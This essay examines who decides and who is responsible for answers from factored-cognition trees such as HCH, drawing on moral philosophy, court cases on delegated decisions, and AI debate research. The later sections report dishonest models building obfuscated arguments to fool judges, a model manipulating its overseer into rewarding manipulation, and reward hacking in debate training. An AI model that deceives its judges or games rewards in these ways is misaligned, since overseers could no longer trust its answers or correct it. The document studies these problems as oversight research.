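This test makes more people responsible because Thompson rejects some familiar excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Every copy of Hugh could truthfully say this, since another copy with the same question would have given the same reply. But Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if the excuse works for one person, it also works for the others who would have stepped in, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other action been sufficient.

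Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive may not have known that a particular crew would skip a safety check, but any competent executive knows that such lapses are likely when a company rewards speed. In a factored-cognition tree the ignorance is deliberate, but the designers arranged it, so only the helpers can plead ignorance.

Even so, Thompson thinks people's individual faults often won't account for all of the harm. After a large oil spill, for example, investigators might give everyone an appropriate share of the blame and find that the harm was greater than those faults combined could explain.

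### When nobody is responsible

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome and none of them is responsible for it. They hold a person responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it, under three conditions. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong, must have contributed causally, and must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

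Under their test, an action helped to cause an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* uses an example from Braham and van Hees (2009) in which three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although any two of them could have done it. The rescue didn't depend on any one walker, but each was a necessary member of a pair strong enough to lift the trunk, so all three helped to cause the rescue.

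The avoidance condition concerns a person's own contribution, so someone can meet it without having had the power to prevent the outcome. If two snipers shoot the same victim, neither can excuse himself by saying that the other would have fired anyway, because each could have avoided being one of the causes. A person meets the condition if some other action had a lower chance of contributing to the outcome, given what the person could reasonably expect others to do.

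Sometimes there is no such course, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at the station or the café. Each picks one, and they miss each other. Neither could have done anything more likely to work, so Braham and van Hees hold neither responsible for the failure to meet.

The two discount rates in the transit tree can produce the same kind of void. Suppose the city could defend using either 2% or 6% throughout, and the harm comes only from using one for running costs and the other for flood damage. Neither helper could have picked a rate more likely to match the other's. Telling them what the rates were for would not have solved the problem unless they could also talk to each other.

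Pettit thought that the discursive dilemma also produced voids, because a committee can reach a verdict that every member opposes. Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted strategically, denying a premise they accepted to block the verdict. Whether there is a void then depends on whether voting that way would have been wrong. This reply has less force in a tree. Ben and Cleo's answers about air pollution led to a conclusion they both rejected, but they could have blocked it only if they had known what their answers were for.

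### Five people and a water main

Suppose a city has to repair a water main and asks a small tree which night to shut it off. Ruth is at the root. She asks Sam which night has the lowest demand for water, and he replies Sunday. She asks Tess whether the hospital could manage for a night without mains water. Tess asks Uma how much water the hospital uses in a night (40,000 litres) and asks Vik how much its reserve tank holds (60,000 litres). According to the hospital's emergency plan, the tank is always full, so Tess replies that the hospital can manage, and Ruth answers Sunday.

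That Sunday, the hospital has drained the tank for an inspection, and several patients miss their dialysis. Vik saw the inspection date on the tank's data sheet. But Tess had asked him for a figure, the rules let him give only a figure, and he didn't know anyone planned to shut off the water.

All five are competent adults who acted freely, so they meet the first condition. They also meet the second. Ruth would not have settled on Sunday if Sam had said Monday, Uma had said 80,000 litres, Vik had said 30,000, or Tess had said no. Without Ruth's answer, the city would not have shut off the main that night.

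None of them meets the third. Sam, Uma and Vik didn't know that their answers could affect any patients, so they had no reason to think that a different answer would be safer. Tess had good reason to believe that the tank was full. Ruth could have named another night, but on her evidence every night was equally safe for the hospital. She could have postponed the repair, but then the main might have burst without warning. Within the tree, nobody is responsible for the missed treatment.

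Ruth still decided on Sunday, for reasons she could explain, just as a surgeon who relies on a mislabelled scan still decides to operate. The void concerns answerability for the harm, and someone can make a decision without being to blame for its results. To show that the answer had no author either, a defender of the fourth view would need a tree in which the root understood as little as Vik did.

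### How rare voids are

In earlier work on committees, Braham and van Hees argued that such voids are unlikely. On their account, Tess escapes responsibility only if she was justified in ruling out an empty tank altogether, not just in thinking it improbable. If she gave it even one chance in a thousand and could have asked one more question, she had a way to make the harm less likely. Her responsibility then depends on whether she could reasonably be expected to check something so improbable.

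Committee members are rarely that certain about what their votes will do. But Braham and van Hees later conceded that this defence is not very convincing outside committees, and a tree is a good example of why. Vik didn't have to rule out harm, because the tree's design kept the possibility from ever occurring to him.

Braham and van Hees's main theorem is that a procedure can be free of both voids and what they call fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any outcome whatever the others do. In an example of fragmentation, a hiring committee's votes tie between a male theorist, a female theorist and a male statistician, and the chair's vote gives the job to the male theorist. On their account, the member who voted for the woman is responsible for the committee's hiring a theorist but not for its hiring a man, while the member who voted for the statistician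 is responsible for its hiring a man but not for its hiring a theorist.

By this definition, a root that is free to return any answer is a dictator. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that under perfect information, where everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps in responsibility if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which always ends up giving one person the choice among all the options. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure which never spreads responsibility over several people must also take this form. So there would have been no void if Ruth had been able to see everything that Vik saw, which suggests that the root's lack of knowledge matters more than the number of people in the tree.

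Sometimes a responsibility void seems to exist only because nobody looked for the people responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its chairmen as saying later that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. Because the commission chose not to say whose fault the failure was, a reader of its report might conclude that it was nobody's.

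### Someone chose to use the tree

Besides the five people in the tree, the case involved an official who asked the tree for a date and then acted on it. Braham and van Hees point out that a verdict about responsibility depends on which choices one includes. A committee member who voted against a bad decision looks innocent if the analysis covers only the vote, but may be partly responsible if it also covers how the committee came to exist, because there might have been no vote if they hadn't agreed to join.

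The void probably disappears if the analysis of the water main includes the official's choice to rely on the tree. The official knew that a hospital depended on the main and could easily have telephoned the hospital, which would have made the harm less likely. The designers could also have done better by letting Vik add a sentence to his figure.

This must have some limit. If someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets and the plant dies, nobody blames the Queen of England, even though the plant would have lived if she had watered it. Similarly, anyone in the city could have telephoned the hospital. The official differs from them because arranging the repair was the official's job, and the designers differ because they wrote the rule that kept Vik quiet.

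Being responsible for using the tree is still different from making its judgments. The official chose to rely on an answer about which night was best without forming an opinion about it. If the tree had been far larger, and Ruth had understood its reasoning no better than someone who knows only algebra understands Hessian-free optimisation, the official would have been responsible for a judgment that perhaps nobody had made.

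Thompson expects that a search for past designers will often run into the problem of many hands again, because many people shape an organisation over the years and some leave. He therefore recommends naming overseers in advance. They must know the organisation well, be independent of it, and change its structure or recommend changes when they find a fault. A city that used trees for its repairs could appoint someone to find out what helpers know but have no room to say. If someone in Vik's position then saw an inspection date and couldn't report it, the city would at least know whom to ask why the rule was still in place.

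## Does the person at the top decide anything?

Before Ruth recommended a night for shutting off the water main, Sam told her that demand was lowest on Sundays, and Tess told her that the hospital could manage. Ruth could have copied Sam's reply without thinking about it. She could also have asked about the dialysis patients, or replied that she couldn't recommend any night. How much a root like Ruth decides depends on which of these she is free to do and whether doing them would change the answer.

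### Reword, split, weigh, ask again, refuse

A root who is also the client can change the question. If the mayor sits at the root of the transit tree and notices that both designs serve the same suburbs, she can ask whether the city needs a new line at all. A hired worker who is asked "A or B?" and must reply with one letter can't do this. He can rephrase the question when he passes it down the tree, but someone else has already chosen the alternatives.

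The first split matters most when it leaves something out. If the root asks about cost and passengers but not about flooding, the helpers may never mention flooding, even if one of them knows about it. In arithmetic the choice makes no difference, since every correct way of splitting 351 × 5,019 gives the same product. If a manual prescribes the split, whoever wrote the manual made the choice instead of the root.

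Most people would say the root decides when it weighs the helpers' replies. Suppose the helpers reply that design A would carry 9,000 more passengers a day and that design B is $370 million cheaper over its lifetime. The replies don't settle how many passengers are worth $370 million, so the root has to. But if the city values each extra daily passenger at $50,000, the passengers are worth $450 million, A wins, and the root has only arithmetic to do. The root also does no weighing if it asks a helper which design is better overall and repeats the reply.

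Asking again uses some of the budget and requires an idea of what to ask. Ruth had plenty of follow-up questions available but no reason to pick the one about inspection dates. In HCH, asking another Hugh the same question may only repeat the mistake. The root learns more by asking something different or, in strong HCH, by asking the Hugh who answered to defend his reply.

Finally, the root can refuse to return a result. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, Vaniver suggested that a Hugh who gets stuck could report that he didn't know how to make progress. The root can send the same message to whoever is waiting for the answer, but this achieves little if that person then puts someone else at the root. A root also needs grounds for refusing, and as Christiano put it, "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system". If Hugh rejects every answer he can't follow, he keeps control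 of the result but loses the answers he most needed the tree for.

### Changing the root, then changing the helpers

An experimenter can measure the root's control over the answer by replacing people and counting how often the answer changes. They would first record the tree's answers to 100 typical questions. They would then put a different person at the root, keep the same helpers, and count how many answers change. Finally, they would restore the original root, replace the helpers with equally competent people, and count again.

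There are two ways to keep the helpers fixed while changing the root. The new root can read the replies that the old root received, which tests only how each root weighs those replies and whether it refuses. Or the new root can put its own questions to the same people, which takes more work but also tests how each root rewords the question, splits it up and asks follow-up questions.

The following numbers are invented. In each of 100 questions, a city has to choose between two designs. One helper reports which design is more useful, another which is cheaper, and another which is less risky. In 40 questions, all three name the same design. In the other 60, one helper disagrees with the other two, and each helper is the odd one out 20 times. If new people replaced the helpers, each would independently name a different design than their predecessor did in one case out of five.

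Leo sits at the root with instructions to return whichever design at least two of his three helpers name. Anyone else who followed those instructions would return the same 100 answers, but replacing the helpers would change about 22 of them. The majority would change in about 10% of the cases where the original helpers agreed and about 30% of the cases where they were divided.

Nora has no instructions about how to combine the replies. She thinks usefulness matters more than cost and risk put together, so she returns whichever design her helper calls more useful. Omar, who might have had her job, gives cost that same priority. They disagree whenever the reports on usefulness and cost name different designs, which happens in 40 cases. Replacing the helpers would change 20 of Nora's answers, because she follows only the usefulness report, which would change in one case in five.

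| Answers that change, out of 100 (invented numbers) | New root, same helpers | Same root, new helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Leo, who follows the majority rule | 0 | 22 |
| Nora, who sets her own priorities | 40 | 20 |

By this measure Leo controls nothing, while Nora has twice as much control as her helpers. Her control reduces theirs only slightly, from 22 to 20, so the root and the helpers do not divide a fixed amount of control between them.

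Nora's method is no more complicated than Leo's, and a simple program could carry out either. But Leo's rule would still apply after he was replaced, and Nora's priority would not. If she wrote her priority into the manual and made every later root follow it, replacing the person at the root would no longer change the answer. She would still influence the answer, but as a designer rather than as the root.

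The result depends on who the replacements are. If Omar had trained in Nora's office and shared her priorities, Nora would seem to have no control. If the new helpers couldn't read a budget, the original helpers would seem to have a great deal of control. A fair test would draw the replacements from people who might really have had those jobs.

The test needs a variation for HCH because Hugh is at every node. Replacing every Hugh with someone else shows whether his judgment matters to the answer, which is the claim behind considered judgment, while replacing only the Hugh at the root shows whether that copy matters. A tree could give a large figure for the first replacement and zero for the second, in which case the answer would depend heavily on Hugh but the copy at the root would have added nothing.

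The test also can't detect a veto that the root never has to use. Suppose Nora would refuse any design that required the city to demolish homes, and Omar wouldn't. If none of the 100 designs requires demolition, replacing her with Omar reveals no difference. Her helpers may have stopped recommending such designs because they knew she would refuse them, and if the same helpers stay, they may keep leaving those designs out under Omar. To find out whether the root has a working veto, somebody would have to plant bad recommendations among the replies and see whether the root passes them on.

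The test of replacing the person at the root and checking whether the answer changes measures that person's control over the answer, which is different from whether he decided it. If a careless root sometimes typed A when he meant B, a careful replacement would change many of the answers, but the careless root didn't decide to make those errors. A judge who acquits a defendant with a perfect alibi has decided the case, even though any other judge would have done the same.

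### A manager with nothing to manage

A reader of Christiano's sequence on iterated amplification raised a more basic objection to the root's role. If the helper in strong HCH is a trained model already more capable than the person at the top, the person doesn't need to split the question. They can give the model the whole question and keep sending the same copy back to work until it finishes.

The reader thought this would remove factored cognition from the scheme. During training, only the person at the top visibly splits questions, so if that person stops, it is no longer clear that anyone does. That leaves a weaker agent overseeing a stronger one that has longer to think. The reader granted that this might work too, but it would be a different scheme.

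Richard Kennaway had raised nearly the opposite worry in the comments on Christiano's HCH post. He argued that even if Hugh passes on only smaller questions and does the rest himself, Hugh at best gets the answer he would have reached without help, only faster. On that account the answer is Hugh's, whereas the other reader thought the person contributes nothing, which makes the answer the helper's.

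The reader also suggested answering the objection to strong HCH by telling the person not to hand over the whole question. The reader pointed out that strong HCH would then no longer be a plain improvement on the weak version, because its designers would be trading some capability for security. The person could also obey the instruction and still decide nothing, by asking the model how to split the question, sending out exactly those subquestions, and then asking the model how to combine the replies.

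A better reply is that being less capable than a helper doesn't make someone redundant when the question is about what they want. A couple who hire an architect may know nothing about load-bearing walls, but they can still choose a smaller kitchen and a larger garden. The person at the root may have nothing to add when the model works out general relativity, but if it recommends design B because it is cheaper, they can still prefer a design that carries more passengers.

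But the architect can influence that choice by showing the couple only drawings with large kitchens. Christiano described a similar danger in training. If the person who rewards the model also relies on its advice, the model might manipulate the person into rewarding manipulation. He mentioned two possible precautions. The person could sometimes work without the model's help, or the researchers could sometimes run the current model against an older version. Both sacrifice some capability to get a judgment that the current model hasn't shaped.

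So the objection holds for a root who can only ask a stronger helper to continue, but it is much less convincing if the root has their own preferences, some independent way to check the advice, and the power to reject it.

### When one person signs and others do the work

Courts have long had to settle who made a decision when an official signed it and other people did the work. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a well-known U.S. Supreme Court case, market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order that limited their fees. The Secretary of Agriculture had signed the order, but an examiner had taken the testimony and an acting secretary had listened to the lawyers. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his employees.

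The law required a full hearing, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if the allegation was true. It summed up the rule as "The one who decides must hear." The Court didn't decide whether the Secretary could lawfully hand the matter to an assistant, but if so, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hold the hearing. The person who decides may still have help. In 2005 a federal court in Maine cited the case when it held that a university's appeal committee could rely on its staff and lawyers.

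The agencies' complaint about the Secretary would ordinarily apply to a root too, because it learns about the transit designs only from its helpers. The comparison isn't exact, since the root can ask to see the reasoning behind a reply. A root would probably satisfy the rule if it read the passenger forecasts and questioned the cost estimate. If it just copied out the letter B, it would not, and the rule would require the city to let whoever had studied the evidence make the choice. Ought's plan to give the workspace to a new person after each reply could also satisfy the rule if the last person read the notes, since the Secretary was accused of neither hearing the evidence nor reading it.

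Proving that somebody failed to consider the evidence is a separate problem. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Secretary's order for lack of a full hearing. The Secretary then set fees for the disputed years at the same level as before, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at a trial about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. He had held several conferences with the examiner and disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials that favoured the agencies.

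In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Secretary of Agriculture's new order and ruled that the lawyers should never have questioned him. The Court compared this to questioning a judge about how he had reached a decision, which would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". The Secretary still had to consider the evidence, but the agencies challenging his order couldn't make him describe how he had done it.

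A tree would make that duty easier to check, because an investigator could see from the root's workspace whether the root had ever opened the cost estimate, without having to ask it. But a record that the root opened the estimate wouldn't show that it had thought about what it read.

British courts have been much more willing to treat an official's work as the minister's own. The principle takes its name from Carltona, a company whose factory the government requisitioned during the Second World War. An assistant secretary had made the order on behalf of the commissioners named in the regulations, and the company argued that the commissioners should have made it personally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1943. Lord Greene said that ministers had too many functions to attend to them all in person, and that officials could act under a minister's authority because the minister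 was constitutionally responsible for what they did.

If the same principle applied to a tree, the answer could count as the root's even if the root had never looked at it. The root would then be answerable for something it neither wrote nor controlled in practice. But the argument depends on the minister running a department and having to account for it to Parliament. A worker who spends fifteen minutes at the root didn't choose the helpers and won't be there when the residents complain. The official who commissioned the tree is much more like the minister, and the root is more like the assistant secretary.

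Some decisions are too serious to share out this way. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) concerned Gerry Adams, an Irish republican whom the British government detained without trial in 1973. Adams tried to escape twice and was convicted and imprisoned for both attempts. The law allowed detention where it appeared to the Secretary of State that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. A junior minister had signed the order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case himself. The Court held that the detention was unlawful and quashed both convictions.

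Lord Kerr, who wrote the judgment, relied first on the wording of the law. One paragraph gave the Secretary of State the power to make a detention order, and a separate paragraph allowed junior ministers to sign it. He thought Parliament must have separated the two on purpose. He also considered the seriousness of the order, which could lead to indefinite imprisonment without trial. It was practical for the Secretary of State to decide personally, since a later one, Merlyn Rees, had considered every such order himself. Lord Kerr contrasted this with an earlier case about minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences, in which the courts had let junior ministers decide. There had been 274 such prisoners to consider in 1990 alone.

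Lord Kerr's distinction between making an order and signing it applies to the root of a tree. Every root returns the final answer, which is like signing the order, but only some roots also make the decision. If the law required a city's mayor to decide personally whether to close a hospital, the city could use a tree to prepare the evidence, but the mayor would still have to form her own view on the closure. She couldn't argue that the tree contained too much work for one person, because the law would require only one judgment from her.

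The ruling was controversial. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona*, wrote that Lord Kerr had cast doubt on whether the Carltona principle still applied. In 2023, Parliament passed two sections of an act meant to reverse the decision retrospectively. According to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, many thought the Court had departed from the settled understanding of how British government works. The dispute is about when a minister must act personally, and neither side thinks a signature proves that the signer considered the case.

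### Does a decision need a mind behind it?

Unlike the cases above, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) arose because no official had thought about the matter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. The official sent it without reading it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

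Two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant, but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had expressed a conclusion without having reached one. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

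The third judge, Justice Kerr, doubted that they would be, given how much government agencies rely on automated systems. He thought the idea of a decision had to change as the way people made decisions changed. To him, it mattered whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand the letter as a decision. If the official had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, nobody would let the office disown it.

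A root that forwards a helper's reply unread is in much the same position as the official. On the majority's approach, the root has made no decision. There might still be a decision if a helper with the authority to choose had reached the same conclusion, but helpers usually have no such authority. If the tree reached its answer through many tiny mechanical steps, perhaps nobody reached the conclusion, and the majority's approach would suggest that the answer is nobody's decision. On Justice Kerr's approach, the root has decided, because its job is to return answers and the answer looks like a decision to anyone who receives it.

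Justice Kerr's rule seems better for the people who have to rely on the answer. Pintarich couldn't have known that the official hadn't read the letter, and a bus company that buys vehicles for design B can't know whether the root read the replies. But a rule about who is bound by an answer doesn't settle whose judgment the answer expresses. The majority was surely right about the official's judgment, since he never thought the office should cancel the interest.

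In October 2018, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018). Legal scholars continued the argument, and *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to call for a more flexible, modern reading of the word "decision".

### When the adviser has already decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further than Justice Kerr by treating a calculation that came before the final answer as a decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the company refused to give details and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

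European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. The EU Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that a score is less obviously a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior.

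That description amounts to half of the swap test. If banks keep the same staff and a different score almost always produces a different result, the score controls the outcome. Under the Court's rule, Leo would not be the one deciding, since he returns whatever the majority of his helpers report. In Nora's case, the decider would be the helper who reports on usefulness, since she follows that report every time. That conclusion about Nora seems hasty, because she follows the report for a reason of her own and could stop. A bank that had thought about its lending policy and chosen to rely on scores could say the same. Changing the root shows what Nora adds, but the Court had no reason to run that test.

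The Court was mainly worried about who would have to explain the result. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't explain it. In the transit tree, residents who ask the root why the city chose design B may learn only that a helper found it cheaper. The person who chose the 2% discount rate could tell them more. By the Court's reasoning, the city should not be able to avoid giving that explanation by calling the choice of rate a preparatory step.

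The ruling wouldn't cover the helper, because it concerns automated processing of personal data, and the helper is a human who picked a rate for a transit project. The Court accepted for the sake of argument that the lender's refusal might be a decision too, which leaves room for more than one decision behind a single result. The helper could have decided how much the future matters, and the root could have decided that cost matters more than passengers.

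## Whether checking every step amounts to endorsing the answer

Suppose the residents who lost their bus route take the city to court, and the city produces a complete record of the transit tree. A competent person approved every step between the passenger counts and design B. The city's lawyer argues that people who approve every step of an argument have approved its conclusion, so design B has the backing of everyone who worked on it. A defender of the first view could likewise argue that if Hugh approved every step in HCH, the conclusion is his, even though no copy of him considered the whole.

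The lawyer needs more than the claim that careful checking makes an answer likely to be right. A calculator's answer is almost always right, whether or not anyone endorses it. Endorsing an answer means standing behind it after considering it, and people sometimes endorse wrong answers.

### How small errors add up

Checking single steps is less reliable than it sounds, even as a way of getting the right answer. If an answer depends on 100 steps, and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

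Repetition helps a great deal. If three people work on each step separately and the tree uses the majority's answer, a step goes wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong, which happens about three times in 10,000. All 100 steps are then right about 97% of the time.

In a test on EleutherAI's blog, errors built up quickly without such repetition. The test used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic problems with nested expressions. Working one step at a time, the model solved 66% of problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problems still helped a lot, since the model solved only 15%, 4% and 2% when it had to answer in one go.

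The 97% figure assumes that the three people make different mistakes, but copies of Hugh would often make the same ones. Suppose half of his errors are slips that affect one copy and not another, and the other half come from something all the copies share, such as a formula he learned wrongly at school. With three copies on each step, all 100 steps would be right about 60% of the time. With a thousand copies on each step, that would rise only to 61%, because the copies would outvote every slip but all repeat the shared mistakes. If Wentworth is right about which messages reach the root, the surviving mistakes may also be unusually persuasive.

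The best reason for calling the answer Hugh's was that nobody else's judgment went into it. That also makes his mistakes harder to catch, because strangers would have different blind spots and could correct more of one another's errors.

A defender of the first view could reply that this matters only on questions of fact. If every copy of Hugh would discount the future at 2%, and no fact settles the rate, their agreement reflects Hugh's judgment rather than a shared mistake. A majority vote that included strangers who preferred 6% would replace his judgment with theirs. This is a good reply, and it suggests using strangers for the arithmetic and copies for the values. In practice the two are hard to separate, because how much to discount the future depends partly on how rich people will be, a question of fact that every copy of Hugh might get wrong.

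### The author who apologises for mistakes

In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965), the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but accepts the blame, in the preface, for the errors that remain. She therefore also believes that at least one of the statements is false. Both attitudes seem reasonable, since she has checked each statement but has made mistakes in every other book she has written.

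Hugh could be in the same position with his 100 steps. If he is 99% sure of each and his doubts are unrelated, he should be only 37% sure that they are all correct. He can approve every step and still reasonably refuse to say that the whole chain is sound. Unlike the discursive dilemma, which needs several people who disagree, this problem can arise for a single person who has made no mistake in reasoning.

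Hugh's confidence that all the steps are right depends on how his doubts about them are related. If all his doubts come from one thermometer that has a 1% chance of being broken, he can be 99% sure that every step is right. In a raffle with 100 tickets and one prize, he can be 99% sure that any given ticket will lose, yet certain that they won't all lose. So 99% confidence in each of 100 steps is compatible with any level of confidence in all of them together, from zero to 99%.

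One response to Makinson's author is that she never fully believed her statements and only thought each very likely. Another is that a reasonable person can accept claims one at a time without accepting them all together. On either account the lawyer is wrong, because the approvals in the city's record don't add up to approval of design B. A stricter response is that she must give up some of her beliefs to be consistent, but she doesn't know which ones, and Hugh wouldn't either.

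Makinson's author is also better placed than anyone in a tree, because she has read her whole book. She can endorse its thesis while expecting a few wrong dates, since she knows that the thesis doesn't depend on any one of them. A helper who approved step 40 doesn't know whether the conclusion would hold without it. The root might find out by asking, but only if it considered that step 40 could be wrong.

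### A flaw that nobody can find

People can build arguments that work the same way as the raffle. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on tests in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had blocked several ways for a dishonest debater to win, such as giving evasive answers or changing what a word meant halfway through. But a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

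Their simplest recipe comes from formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. He picks another claim, A, which is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. He then supports each assertion with two more of the same kind. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, and the one false assertion is equally likely to be any of them.

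The opponent knows that F is false but can only object that each assertion has about a 0.8% chance of being wrong. A judge who is 99% confident in every step has therefore judged each one about as well as anyone could, even though the conclusion is certainly false.

The dishonest debater looks for a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports his answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

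Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime even when nobody can find its factors. A debater who wants to call it prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. His opponent knows that one of these claims must be wrong, but could only identify it by finding a factor. They didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest proof looks so different. For the physics problems, they couldn't find any feature that distinguished the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, with around 30 steps written out before the debaters were even halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

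The same problem arises in an HCH tree, even though nobody in it is trying to win a debate. In the comments, one of the researchers explained that the equivalent for amplification is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. People can't always tell a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer from one with a good split and a right answer unless they unpack the whole tree. A dishonest model might produce a bad split on purpose, and Hugh might produce one by accident, though presumably less often.

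The physicist who loses such a debate has a sound opinion of the whole argument but no specific objection to any step. According to Barnes and Christiano, this is normal for experts. They can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer in many more cases than they can prove it in steps a layperson could check, because their trust in a method may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems. An expert can therefore endorse an answer without endorsing any particular chain of steps, and can reject an answer after approving every step. The lawyer's principle would require the physicist to accept the false conclusion.

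Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up unless it has many flaws. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that the honest one could quote the unsupported passage. One of the researchers agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate and HCH had been attractive because they might establish answers whose full arguments were far too long for that.

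### Making the other side find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and they continue until they reach something a human can judge directly. Alice gains points when she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses the same number of points.

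Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points, and if she hides the flaw the same way again, his next figure will be off by about one. She can't gain much from errors that small. In earlier versions of recursive debate, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim, and he would usually have picked the wrong one.

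Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can always earn a certain minimum in this game, no matter what Bob does. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can use a limited amount of computing beyond hers to keep her average earnings close to what her correct answers alone would bring. An Alice who has learned to play the game as well as possible will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly, provided suitable arguments exist for them.

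A suitable argument must meet two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that her own way of splitting the question produces, and the argument must be stable, meaning small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

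Their example is the claim that most published studies support a certain drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the claim. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could make it certain, as in the raffle, that the conclusion is unsupported. The method takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims. Each split also has to be small, because every subclaim Alice adds to it multiplies Bob's work by about eight.

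The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three of the researchers found and corrected the mistake. The mistake is a fair illustration of the preface paradox, since the original authors had presumably checked every line.

These rules let Bob defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but they also make a true argument lose if it is unstable. A correct answer may therefore be impossible to defend if every way of splitting the question makes the answer depend on too many things at once. It is not yet known whether most important questions have a stable argument.

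The theorem also can't help the city's lawyer, because it assumes what he has to prove. In the researchers' model, someone has a plan for answering the question that uses human judgment at certain steps, and the right answer is whatever the plan would produce if carried out in full. The researchers show how to get that answer with little work, but they haven't shown that a person whose small judgments were used to choose a bus route, for example, would endorse the route.

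Attempts to train models this way are at an early stage. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small models with one to eight billion parameters to answer questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's rewards remained near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their debates were also short, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments directly, so the result is little evidence about what a much stronger model could learn.

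Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success with a simpler version, in which one model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a third judges the exchange. When they trained the first model without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell, so the judge was approving more and more wrong solutions. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in best accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the known answers. But the critic learned to write in capital letters about catastrophic flaws, and the researchers had to limit the length of its replies to stop accuracy from collapsing.

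In their plan, people write the rules of debate and audit the results, while the model judges individual answers. This could well produce better answers than human judges would, but no person would have endorsed any particular answer, or even any step of one.

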